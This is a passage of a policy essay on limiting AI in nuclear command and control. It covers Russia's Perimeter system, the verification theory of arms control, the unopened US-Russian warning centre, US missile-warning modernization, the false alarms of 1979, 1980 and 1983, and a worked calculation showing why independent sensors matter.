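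Yarynich thought that Perimeter also made war by mistake less likely. Without it, a leader who receives an uncertain warning might feel forced to launch before the missiles land. With Perimeter, he can activate the system and wait. If the attack is real and kills him, the crew can still retaliate. If the alarm is false, no bombs explode, so the second condition isn't met and the missiles aren't launched. Few proposals about AI in nuclear command would do as much to reduce the pressure to launch on a leader with ten minutes to decide.

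The argument holds only if the leader trusts Perimeter enough to wait and the sensors and links work. A nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb during a crisis, combined with a communications failure, might meet all three conditions without any attack by another state. The officers in the bunker would then be the only safeguard against a nuclear war started by mistake, and they would know almost nothing about what was happening outside.

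### Whether a launch ban would reach Perimeter

If Yarynich's account still holds and the officers have a real choice, Perimeter would comply with a ban on automated launch decisions, because a person decides whether to launch after machines report the explosions and broken communication links. Russia could even replace the sensor logic with a trained model without breaking the ban.

The case is harder if the officers have standing orders to launch once the three conditions are met. A human still launches the missiles, but the leaders made the real decision earlier, when they activated the system, and a machine determined that the conditions had been met. Russia could argue that this is normal military discipline, since missile crews everywhere obey orders without debating them. But an ordinary crew obeys an order from someone who knows an attack is under way, whereas these officers would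 rely on an authorization given before any bomb had exploded.

A version of Perimeter with no crew would break the ban under any natural reading, though Russia could argue, as Türkiye did in Geneva, that authorization in advance is enough. To exclude that argument, a ban would need explicit wording, such as a requirement that a person approve each launch after the system has detected the attack. That wording would permit Perimeter as Yarynich described it.

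Perimeter therefore gives Russia reason to care how a launch ban is worded, but Russia would need to reject a ban altogether because of Perimeter only if the system is more automatic than he said. A broad limit would be more awkward for Russia, because it could cover the sensors and require Russia to say something about the crew.

### Russian statements that humans remain in control

A government may refuse to sign a pledge it intends to keep because it dislikes the other signatories, the forum or being asked, so a refusal is not evidence that it plans to delegate launch to machines. In a comment to the UN that the Arms Control Association dates to December 2024, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and held the human decision-maker responsible for the use of force. In the same comment, it opposed including "meaningful human control" in international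 agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition.

In the English text quoted by Strategic Simplicity, Russia's national report to the NPT conference that opened in April 2026 says that under Russian doctrine the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons. It also says that Russia ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" and calls this approach "an absolute constant". Strategic Simplicity describes this as encouraging and as the first known Russian statement of the kind. Kommersant, reporting the passage, added that Russian authorities had repeatedly indicated that the world would one day need agreements limiting AI, but thought it too early to discuss them.

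The wording is broader than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed to, because "the field of nuclear weapons" could include warning and planning as well as the decision to use the weapons. It is also vaguer, because "decisive involvement" might mean an officer in a bunker with a free choice, or a leader who authorizes retaliation hours in advance. Russia describes its own practice and promises nothing to other states, so it could change that practice without breaking its word. Even so, this is roughly the declaration Dean had asked for two years earlier, and Russia asked for nothing in return.

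### Four explanations

Any account of the refusals has to explain why Russia states the principle unilaterally but will not affirm it jointly with other states or accept it as an obligation.

Of the possible reasons for Russia's refusals, its objection to the forum explains the least. The organizers of the REAIM summits did not invite Russia to the first one in 2023, and in its 2026 paper Russia calls the summits "destructive" and accuses a narrow circle of states of writing rules to impose on everyone else. That is a fair complaint about a forum that excluded it. But Russia has also objected to Mexico's draft in the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, and it considers the Conference on Disarmament impractical. It prefers the UN Disarmament Commission and the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons, which both work by consensus, so it seems to care more about being able to block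 a decision than about which states take part.

The value of ambiguity helps explain why Russia insists that states choose their own forms of control, and why its national report warns that more transparency can increase strategic risks. But it does not explain why Russia opposes a bare principle, especially now that it has published one. If ambiguity about Perimeter were essential, Russia would hardly have volunteered that human judgement is decisive.

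Distrust is a better-supported explanation for Russia's refusals. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, saying the countries had signed their earlier treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Trump administration considered it obsolete because it did not include China, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

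Each side blames the other. Before the expiry, Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's main numerical limits if Washington did the same. Ryabkov (2026) said in *Is There a Future for Arms Control*, a speech in Moscow that April, that the Americans "categorically rejected" this. *Strategic Simplicity* calls the offer empty, because Russia still refused inspections and talks on a successor. The offer had some value, since a ceiling both sides respect is better than none, but without inspections neither side could have been sure the other was respecting it.

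The end of New START leaves any future rule on AI without a working model of inspection or officials who meet regularly to resolve complaints. Trust among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states is also low. Russia has alleged that Britain and France are considering secretly transferring nuclear weapon components to Ukraine. The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* traces this claim to a report by Russia's foreign intelligence service.

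Distrust only partly explains the timing of Russia's refusals. Russia was already resisting new rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva before it invaded Ukraine. It published its statement on human judgement within three months of New START's expiry, when relations on arms control were about as bad as they had been in decades. The US-China statement also showed that a joint sentence on human control does not require much trust.

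The remaining explanation is that Russia is bargaining over wider disputes. It opened its October 2025 statement by demanding that nobody separate AI in nuclear command from strategic stability. Ryabkov described what that includes in his April speech. He wants Britain and France in any multilateral nuclear talks, and he objects to the planned US "Golden Dome" missile defence, American intermediate-range missiles based abroad and NATO's expansion. He said arms control cannot be separated from the overall state of relations. RTVE reported that he repeated the point the day after the Shenzhen summit, saying any security agreement would have to cover all the factors that affect strategic stability, including new military technologies. It also reported that he said the declaration might be a starting point for dialogue, but saw no basis for talks in the near future.

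Russia does not apply this rule to its own proposals. With China, it has long promoted a separate treaty against weapons in space, where it fears US superiority, and Ryabkov insists that the rules be legally binding. He also praises, as a step towards that treaty, a political pledge by 37 states not to be the first to put weapons in orbit. So Russia accepts binding rules, voluntary pledges and talks on a single technology when they would restrain the United States, but rejects all three as premature for AI in nuclear command.

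That contrast makes bargaining the most convincing of the four explanations, though the word may suggest more of a plan than Russia has. There is no public evidence that Moscow has offered to accept a launch ban in exchange for concessions such as limits on missile defence. The pledge would also be a poor bargaining chip, because Washington wants it only mildly and Russia has already conceded most of it in its national report. Russian officials may simply refuse to let other governments choose which nuclear problems to discuss separately. If so, better definitions or a smaller forum would not overcome that refusal. Talks that included missile defence and the British and French arsenals might, but they would be much harder to arrange than agreement on a sentence about human control.

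## Secrecy about command systems and the warning centre that never opened

Like Russia, the other eight nuclear-armed states hide most of how their command systems work between an alarm and a launch. They all have a stronger military reason to hide this than to hide how many warheads they have. Their secrecy makes any limit on AI hard to check, but a broad limit would be much harder to check than a launch ban.

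### Why command systems are the closer secret

For years the United States and Russia told each other how many strategic warheads they had deployed, and under New START they let inspectors check. Neither gave the other similar access to the bunkers, networks and software that would carry an order to fire.

A warhead deters an enemy who knows about it, and knowing how many there are does little to help that enemy destroy them. Details of a command system are more useful to an attacker, because the system has to survive and may have only a few essential parts. Suppose a country has 400 missiles in silos and six stations that can relay the launch order. To stop retaliation, an enemy would have to destroy all 400 silos or, if it knew where the stations were, those six.

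Details about timing and software are just as revealing. If the enemy learned that the country needs at least 12 minutes to detect an attack and issue an order, it could look for a weapon that arrives in 10. If it learned which readings a warning model tends to filter out, it could disguise an attack as one of them, or send false signals to set off an alarm. It might not need nuclear weapons to exploit these weaknesses. Su and colleagues count NC3 among the possible targets of AI-enabled conventional weapons, which they think could give countries with limited technology new ways to disrupt a stronger opponent's forces.

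### How much openness a deal needs, and how much a state can bear

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom limit their weapons when an arms race costs both sides so much. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. With enough access, inspectors would detect cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other. But inspectors also see other things, some of which would help their government in a war.

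In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches for it. Each attempt costs the cheating state *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state still detects it with probability τ. Detection or success ends the deal, and the cheat loses *S*, the most that the deal could be worth to it. Let *G* be the advantage of having the new weapons over being caught and punished. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, a deal can hold if

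[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the cheat's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 10, λ is 0.2, *k* is 1 and *G* is 30. The expected gain is then 5, and the expected loss reaches 5 only if the chance of detection is at least 37.5%. If *G* rises to 45, the chance of detection must be at least 75%. The deal therefore requires enough openness to make detection that likely, and the minimum rises with the temptation to cheat. Spies and satellites can sometimes provide this openness without help from the state they are watching, but otherwise that state has to reveal more itself.

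There is also a maximum amount of access that a state can safely allow. The more the watching state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would rather exploit its knowledge than keep the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum access it requires does not exceed this maximum. If the state in the example could safely allow enough access for a 50% chance of detection, it could accept the deal that needs a 37.5% chance but not the one that needs 75%.

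Coe and Vaynman conclude that if openness carried no military risk, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. On this view, distrust alone should lead governments such as those in Washington, Beijing and Moscow to demand inspections, and it prevents an agreement when the inspections themselves carry a military risk.

Among the historical cases, Iraq in the 1990s is the closest to nuclear command. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so anyone who inspected it properly would have learned how to get at him. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and Washington was trying to have him overthrown. A nuclear-armed state that opened its command posts would similarly show a possible enemy how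 to reach its leaders or cut them off.

One weakness of the theory when applied to AI is that Coe and Vaynman rely largely on officials' beliefs to judge how dangerous openness was, and officials may exaggerate the danger. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that in the 1980s Soviet political leaders decided the military was resisting missile inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power, and then accepted inspections. Some of the secrecy around command systems may have similar motives, though outsiders cannot tell how much.

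The theory is also about governments that know they would gain from a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to worry about checking one. Russia has refused even joint declarations that nobody would check, so secrecy can't be the main explanation for its behaviour.

### A missile count, a launch ban and a broad limit

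A limit on missiles in silos requires little openness, because satellites can photograph the silos. Satellites were not enough in 1964, when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles. Washington wanted to inspect both missile bases and space-launch sites, and Moscow refused. By the 1970s the Americans no longer asked for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give more weight to the fact that space rockets by then looked different from missiles and flew from different kinds of site. A 1971 US intelligence estimate supports their view, since it attributed the improvement to these visible differences. Neither development would help much with software, because a satellite cannot photograph who, or what, approves a launch.

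To verify a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, inspectors would have to trace the launch order from the president to the missile and confirm that no machine could start it. They would see the codes, the links and the final switches. An enemy would need the same information to block the order, so a state would tolerate almost no openness here.

But the minimum may be close to zero as well. A secret automatic launch system does not deter an enemy who has never heard of it, although it might still fire missiles that would otherwise be lost. If *G* in the example fell from 30 to 5, the expected gain from cheating would only equal its cost, and the state would have no reason to cheat even if nobody could catch it. A launch ban could therefore work without inspections if governments see little advantage in what it forbids. It would depend on that condition more than most agreements do. Coe and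 Vaynman assume that everyone finds out once a state has succeeded in arming, which is reasonable for a fleet or a tested bomb, but a change in launch software could stay secret indefinitely.

Verifying a broad limit on AI in nuclear command would require a lot of openness, but states can safely allow only a little. Governments want better missile warning, so they would be tempted to cheat. Inspectors would have to see which models process the data in each warning centre, what those models are allowed to do, and whether officers can hold back the models' output. That would also show inspectors what the warning system notices and what it misses. For most versions of a broad limit, probably no level of openness would satisfy one side and be safe for the other.

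Vaynman and Volpe help explain why software is hard to limit. They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, asking how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each one. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is in wide use, a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies with both problems, such as drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. They find almost no agreements covering these technologies, and the exception, the ban on biological weapons, has serious verification problems.

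The main example is anti-satellite weapons. The superpowers tried to limit them three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections could in principle have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information inspections disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

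Warning software is neither a weapon nor a delivery vehicle, so it falls outside the 24 technologies, but it has the same two problems in an unusual form. A broad limit would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden military uses inside the same command post. The same model on the same server may either advise an officer or bypass him, depending on one setting. Armed forces also use AI for intelligence, planning and logistics, so an inspector who learned how AI works in a warning centre might also learn a good deal about their conventional forces.

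The machinery that launches nuclear weapons is less widespread, but that does little to make a launch ban easier to inspect. According to Vaynman and Volpe, states accepted intrusive inspections of civilian nuclear plants partly because the plants revealed little about the rest of their military power. Inspecting a launch system might also expose few other secrets, but the system itself is secret.

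Better monitoring tools may not solve this. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies both theories to limits on training large AI models and warns that analysis good enough to catch a forbidden training run can also extract other secrets from the same data. States would then offer less data. Training limits are also easier to verify than limits on AI in nuclear command, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a conspicuous supply of electricity, while a trained model running in a bunker needs far less of either.

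### The 1988 agreement on launch notifications

States have still made binding rules close to nuclear command. On 31 May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The U.S. State Department's text of the *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and area of impact. Earlier agreements covered only some launches. The 1971 agreement, for example, applied to missiles that would fly beyond the launching country's territory toward the other party, so a test entirely inside the Soviet Union required no notice.

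The negotiators let governments keep several details secret. For a launch from a submarine, a government need only name the sea or bay, or a quadrant covering about a quarter of an ocean, so the notice does not reveal the submarine's position. The government also decides how large an impact area to announce. A notice stays valid for four days, and the government does not have to explain a delay or cancellation within that time.

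The agreement has no article on verification and hardly needs one. A missile launch is hot enough for warning satellites to detect, so a government that failed to give notice would soon have to explain itself. It would also gain very little from an unannounced test, which might frighten a nuclear-armed neighbour for no purpose. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the temptation to cheat is tiny and the other side's sensors provide more than enough openness. Satellites cannot detect that a launch is only a test, so the notice supplies that information.

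The final negotiation was quick. President Reagan had proposed launch notices in 1982, and they spent years in the draft of START, a much larger treaty on strategic weapons. In mid-May 1988 the Americans suggested agreeing on them separately. The Soviets accepted, and the two foreign ministers signed the agreement about two weeks later, according to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). START itself took until 1991. Moscow gave up nothing by separating launch notices from the rest of strategic arms control, though Russia now calls it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from the rest of strategic stability.

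A rule on AI could require notices like those for launches, but it would be harder to find an event for them to cover. Both sides can see a launch, whereas no sensor registers when an officer stops checking a model's output. The nearest equivalent might be notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, which European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests as a voluntary measure. Such notice would reduce the danger that one side mistakes an exercise for an attack, but it would not limit what AI does in a warning centre.

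### The centre that never opened

Twelve years later, on 4 June 2000, Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a more ambitious agreement in Moscow to create a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center. American and Russian officers would work shifts there together and tell each other about missile launches their warning systems detected. The two countries had already run a temporary joint centre in Colorado Springs over the turn of the millennium, in case computer faults caused a false alarm. The plan for the permanent centre was to spend $7 million on a renovated schoolhouse and finish by June 2001, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000).

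The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) sets out what the officers would have exchanged. For each missile, they would report the time and place of launch, the general type, the direction of flight and, if known, the area and time of impact. They would begin with launches of their own countries' long-range missiles and space rockets, then add shorter-range missiles and finally some launches by other countries. A Russian officer who saw an unexplained track could have asked the American at the next desk what the American system had detected.

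To protect secrets, the agreement required each side to supply only processed information, without saying which satellite or radar it came from. Neither could share the other's information with anyone else without written permission. But each country had to report the launches it detected, so a missing report would still have hinted at a gap in its sensors. Both governments accepted that risk on paper. The agreement entered into force on signature, which makes it a rare binding commitment to share the output of nuclear warning systems.

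Two clauses in the memorandum largely explain why the centre never operated. The governments left taxes and customs duties for later, and they agreed not to begin construction until they had settled who would pay for any damage.

The U.S. State Department's leaked cable *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008) says the failure to resolve liability and taxation had impeded the centre since 2000. The Americans wanted liability protection based on an agreement about disposing of plutonium, but the Russians replied that the centre would contain no nuclear material. When the Russians asked what damage the Americans had in mind, the examples included a drunken visitor wrecking the computers and an accident in the car park.

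By the end of the day, the Russian lawyers had provisionally accepted that the two governments would not sue each other and that US officials would have some protection. They would not extend that protection to American contractors, who they thought should buy insurance and answer to Russian law like anyone else. The head of the Russian delegation said his ministry could not justify corporate immunity to the Russian parliament. Taxes also remained unresolved because they were a matter for the finance ministry.

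Politics must explain why small disputes over insurance and a car park held up the centre for eight years, because governments that badly wanted it would have found a way to insure it. The project had already lost momentum in late 2000, as Clinton was leaving office, and it waited again while George W. Bush reviewed policy towards Moscow, as Fox News reported in 2001. Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, summarized in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that the uncertainty created by a change of leader can make arms control possible, but here the change seems only to have caused delay. In August 2008, weeks after the lawyers' meeting, Russia went to war with Georgia, which is unlikely to have made the project more urgent in Washington.

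The case for blaming secrecy is weaker. The temporary centre in Colorado had worked, which showed that the two governments could share warning data. The cable records no dispute about secrets, although one was unlikely to come up at a meeting of liability lawyers. Secrecy may have contributed indirectly by making the centre less useful. Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2001 that Russian officers would not rely on American information during a crisis, and that Washington should help Russia repair its own warning system instead. An officer who receives a processed report without its source has little way to check it. If officers were going to trust the centre least during a crisis, neither government had much reason to give way on taxes to get it opened.

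Liability and tax were thus the direct obstacle to opening the centre, at least until 2008, and nobody removed it because the centre was a low political priority. Secrecy mattered far less than either. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could also fail to open, since agreeing to exchange information is easier than finding the people, the building and the money to do it.

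### Declared procedures without open code

If checking is too dangerous, governments could settle for declarations. A state could announce that only a named leader can authorize nuclear use, that people hold the codes, and that a person must approve each launch after an attack has been detected. It could do this without revealing the location of its bunkers or any of its software. The European Leadership Network similarly argues for starting with exchanges on national principles of human control, and for having each nuclear-armed state review its own safeguards. It adds that leaders should at least know when AI has produced an assessment, and should have the authority and time to disregard it.

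This is a good reply to the claim that secrecy rules out a launch ban. Governments would declare who decides on a launch, which several have already described in general terms, and the ban would need few checks if the temptation to break it is as small as it appears. The reply is much weaker for a broad limit, because a useful declaration would have to disclose what the models do and what the officers can see.

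Other governments would still have to take a great deal on trust, because they could not tell whether the software matched the declaration, whether the officers were free to refuse, or whether a leader had authorized an automatic launch in advance. A defector or a leaked document might expose a lie, but nobody could count on that. A truthful declaration could also become false, because a technician could change the launch software overnight, whereas rebuilding a missile force takes years. The government might change the software during a crisis, when the declaration mattered most.

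## Modernizing missile warning in the United States

Many officials would oppose a broad limit even if inspectors could check it, because it might forbid software they want. Their argument is easiest to examine in the United States, which is replacing most of its missile-warning and command systems and publishes budgets and audits of the work.

### What the United States is replacing

Much of the American command system dates from the Cold War. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a 1960s architecture with many analogue parts that engineers are only now replacing with digital ones. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of running and modernizing US nuclear forces at $946 billion over ten years. The services have to keep the old command systems working while they build new ones (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Admiral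 Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces, calls the effort "once-in-every-other-generation" (Salem, *STRATCOM*).

Six satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System now detect the heat of missile launches, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). Destroying a handful of them would blind much of the warning system, and General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called them "big, fat, juicy targets". Four more advanced satellites are to succeed them directly, two in geosynchronous and two in polar orbit, according to MeriTalk, a trade news site. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, says the geosynchronous pair will detect "faster and dimmer missiles". Lockheed Martin's contract for that pair has reached about $8.2 billion, SatNews (2026) reported.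 The company finished the first satellite in January 2026, four months late. The programme's sensors had cost about $340 million more than planned because of complex software and engineering problems, according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*.

Four satellites would still be easy to target, so the Space Development Agency plans to put at least 300 to 500 more into low orbit for missile warning, tracking and communications. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, puts their cost at nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029. Each will last about five years. A third group, in medium orbit, will begin with 12 satellites.

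These programmes are late too. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July, reports that the first low-orbit warning satellites were 13 months behind schedule by early 2026 and that the first medium-orbit launch has slipped from September 2026 to May 2027. Officials blamed parts shortages, slow assembly of circuit boards and trouble with the laser links between satellites.

On the ground, the military is upgrading its large warning radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts and California, partly to detect hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets. Hays points out that the closure of two radars in Texas and Georgia left a gap to the south, and that in 2021 China tested a weapon that could approach from there. A new ground system called FORGE will process data from the new infrared satellites. The Air Force is also replacing its airborne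 command posts, and the designers of the next communications satellites, due by the 2030s, have allowed for the use of AI.

### What commanders want AI to do

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He asked for data scientists to help bring machine learning into the nuclear systems. Correll wants to combine data from space sensors and intelligence agencies and have AI flag signs of change long before a human analyst could, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also wants decision-support and wargaming tools, but said the country was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use.

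Other officers have spoken of speeding up decisions and making sure that orders get through, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. They said humans would always be "in or at least on the loop", which is looser than the official policy of keeping a human in the loop for all critical actions. They agreed, however, that a machine alone would never decide on nuclear use. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* recommends that the Pentagon use language models to study how a crisis might escalate.

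Faster and more agile missiles are a large part of the case for AI. A ballistic missile follows a predictable arc once its engine stops, but a glide vehicle can turn, so several sensors may have to follow it in succession. Hays expects AI to decide which sensor tracks what and to combine their data, even during an attack or when communications are poor. He thinks this would also reduce false alarms. The engineering articles he cites for these gains are about air and missile defence and naval combat, so they support his claims about nuclear warning only indirectly.

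Cyber defence is a less controversial use of AI. Digital equipment gives hackers more ways in than the analogue equipment it replaces, and software that spots unusual traffic could help to keep them out. Scharre and Depp say work in this area continues, though in June 2026 they judged that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than other uses. The department had used AI in recent operations mainly to support intelligence analysis and planning, most notably for Iran.

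The commanders' statements are compatible with this judgement, because the commanders were mostly describing what they want. Priorities may also change. On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster and gave it 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). For now, though, a broad limit would mostly restrict the United States' future options. That should make it easier to accept today than in ten years, but officials are often reluctant to give up a tool before they know what it can do.

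### Three worries about a broad limit

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, rejects the slogan "no AI in NC3" and told ChinaTalk that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex". People who share his view can make three arguments against a broad limit.

One objection to a binding limit is that it would freeze old technology. Suppose a treaty signed in 2027 let states keep the models they already used for missile warning but banned new ones. By about 2032 the United States would have replaced most of the low-orbit satellites whose data those models had learned from, and other countries would have kept changing their missiles. The models would get worse every year because engineers could not retrain them. This is a strong argument against banning new models, but a much weaker one against requiring officers to review a model's output, since engineers could still improve the model at any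 time. Neither rule would stop the United States from buying better satellites and radars, which account for most of the modernization described above.

The second worry is that a broad limit would bind careful states more than careless ones. Other governments can read in GAO's audits which American warning satellites are late and why. China and Russia publish nothing comparable about theirs, so Washington would probably get caught if it broke the rule, and they might not. This difference matters less than it would if each side's warning software threatened the other, because accurate warning in Moscow also protects Americans, who would be among the victims of a Russian false alarm. The United States therefore has less to fear from a good model that Russia keeps secretly than from a bad one, and a broad limit that nobody can check would not remove the bad one.

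Finally, a broad limit might accidentally forbid useful software. The new low-orbit satellites will serve both missile warning and missile defence, so a rule written for nuclear command could restrict the software that aims conventional interceptors. Even the Pentagon might struggle to list what the rule covered. GAO found six contractors working on different parts of the medium-orbit programme, with differing approaches to software, and contractors for the second batch of low-orbit warning satellites do not have to report their software spending. The rule could exempt missile defence and cyber defence by name, but a state could then keep a prohibited model by labelling it as one of these.

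### Speed and opacity

Critics think that using AI in missile warning would create new dangers. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, argues in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that AI will leave less time for human judgement. He worries that commanders under pressure will choose from a list of responses generated by an algorithm and overlook better options that are not on it.

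The commanders' language gives some support to this. Detecting a missile a minute earlier gives a president one more minute, whereas "accelerating" a decision can mean either leaving the president more of the available time or having the decision made sooner. If the president has ten minutes and software cuts the staff's assessment from four minutes to one, the president gains three minutes to think, unless the procedure requires an answer by the seventh minute. The outcome depends more on the procedure than on the software, and officials have not said publicly what the procedure would be.

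Opacity is a more serious objection. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on military AI in general by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that trained models fail unpredictably when conditions differ from those in their training data. A targeting model that works well in one place can give confident but wrong answers in another, and its operators may not notice. The argument is especially strong for nuclear warning, because no model can learn from a real nuclear missile attack.

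Even some supporters of AI in warning accept part of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* predicts that AI will appear first in warning sensors and decision support. It says better detection could strengthen deterrence, but only if the government manages hazards such as false outputs, software flaws and automation bias. The moderator of the *PONI Live Debate* at CSIS, a Washington think tank, said that AI would influence nuclear decisions "whether decision-makers realize it or not".

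### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Both sides can test their arguments on three well-known false alarms, all from the era of fixed-rule software.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because simulated attack data had got into the live system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launches. They concluded within minutes that the alarm was false, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

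On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces showed constantly changing numbers of incoming missiles. A faulty chip was putting wrong digits into routine messages that should have reported zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers saw that the numbers differed between command posts and that the sensors had detected nothing. The fault recurred three days later.

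On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Oko satellites reported one missile, then four more. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had apparently registered as the heat of missile engines. Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm to be false, though he later said it had carried the highest reliability rating. He doubted it because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because ground radars did not confirm it.

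These cases show that the older systems were not especially safe, so a limit that kept them in place would not preserve a good safety record. But better detection would not have prevented the two American alarms, because the sensors were right and the errors arose in the computers that passed on and displayed the results. A program that constantly compared the displays with the raw sensor data might have caught both errors, and it would not have needed machine learning.

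The Soviet alarm is the best case for AI of the three, because a model trained on many cloud reflections might have recognized this one. But it would have needed examples from the right angle and season, and Oko had only recently gone on duty. The United States will have a similar problem as long as it replaces its low-orbit satellites every five years, because each new type of sensor starts with little data of its own. A second satellite at a different angle would probably also have exposed the error. The Space Development Agency says its warning satellites will provide this double view of the whole Earth, and no proposed limit on AI would prevent this.

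The American cases give more support to the critics' concern about opacity. The officers could check the display by asking the sensor stations what they had seen. With only a trained model's combined picture, they would have had nothing to compare it with. All three alarms also took minutes to check, so a procedure that required a faster answer would have been dangerous.

However, people overruled the machine all three times, which seems to weaken the claim that officers will defer to software. Three successes are weak evidence, though, because a failure might have left nobody to study it. The officers also knew that their systems were crude, and they might have found it harder to distrust a model that had been right for ten years.

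### How much a second sensor is worth

The three cases suggest that independent checks matter more than the quality of any single sensor. A calculation with invented numbers shows the limits of relying on one sensor. Suppose that one suspicious event in 10,000 is a real attack, as in the example of the president who saw a 97% rating, and that a sensor flags 99% of real attacks and one harmless event in 1,000. Out of ten million suspicious events, 1,000 are attacks. The sensor flags 990 of them and 9,999 harmless events, so about 9% of its alarms are real.

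A better model could cut false alarms to a tenth. The sensor would then flag about 1,000 harmless events, and about half of its alarms would be real.

Suppose the military adds a second, equally accurate sensor, such as a radar alongside a satellite, and officers believe an alarm only if both sensors raise it. If the sensors' errors are independent, both detect 99% of 99% of the attacks, or about 980. Both also flag one in a million harmless events (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), or about 10 false alarms. About 99% of joint alarms are then real.

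The calculation assumes that the two sensors' false alarms are independent. Suppose instead that one trained model processes the data from both sensors, and a flaw in it causes one in ten of each sensor's false alarms to appear on the other as well. The chance of a joint false alarm on a harmless event rises from one in a million to about one in 10,000. There are then about 1,008 joint false alarms, and the chance that a joint alarm is real falls back to about 50%.

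| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Attacks flagged | Harmless events flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, 1 false alarm in 1,000 | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| One sensor, 1 false alarm in 10,000 | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors, 1 in 1,000 each | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Two sensors with a shared model, 1 in 1,000 each, a tenth in common | 980 | 1,008 | 49% |
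| Two sensors with a shared model, 1 in 10,000 each, a tenth in common | 980 | 100 | 91% |

The last row is the most relevant to modernization. The shared model makes each sensor ten times better, yet a joint alarm is less trustworthy than one from two of the old sensors working separately. At the original false-alarm rate, if the two sensors shared just one false alarm in 100, the chance that a joint alarm is real would fall from 99% to about 90%.

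Defenders of AI can reasonably cite the improvement from 9% to 50%. Giving each sensor its own better model, with no errors in common, would do even better, and a limit that prevented this would make false alarms harder to rule out. Critics can object to sensors sharing a model. Plans to fuse data from every sensor into one picture could remove the independence that makes two sensors so much better than one, and nobody would notice until both were wrong together. Hays writes approvingly of sensors that would work as a coherent "kill web". That design may be good for shooting down missiles, when a wrong guess wastes an interceptor, but it is riskier for deciding whether a nuclear attack is under way.

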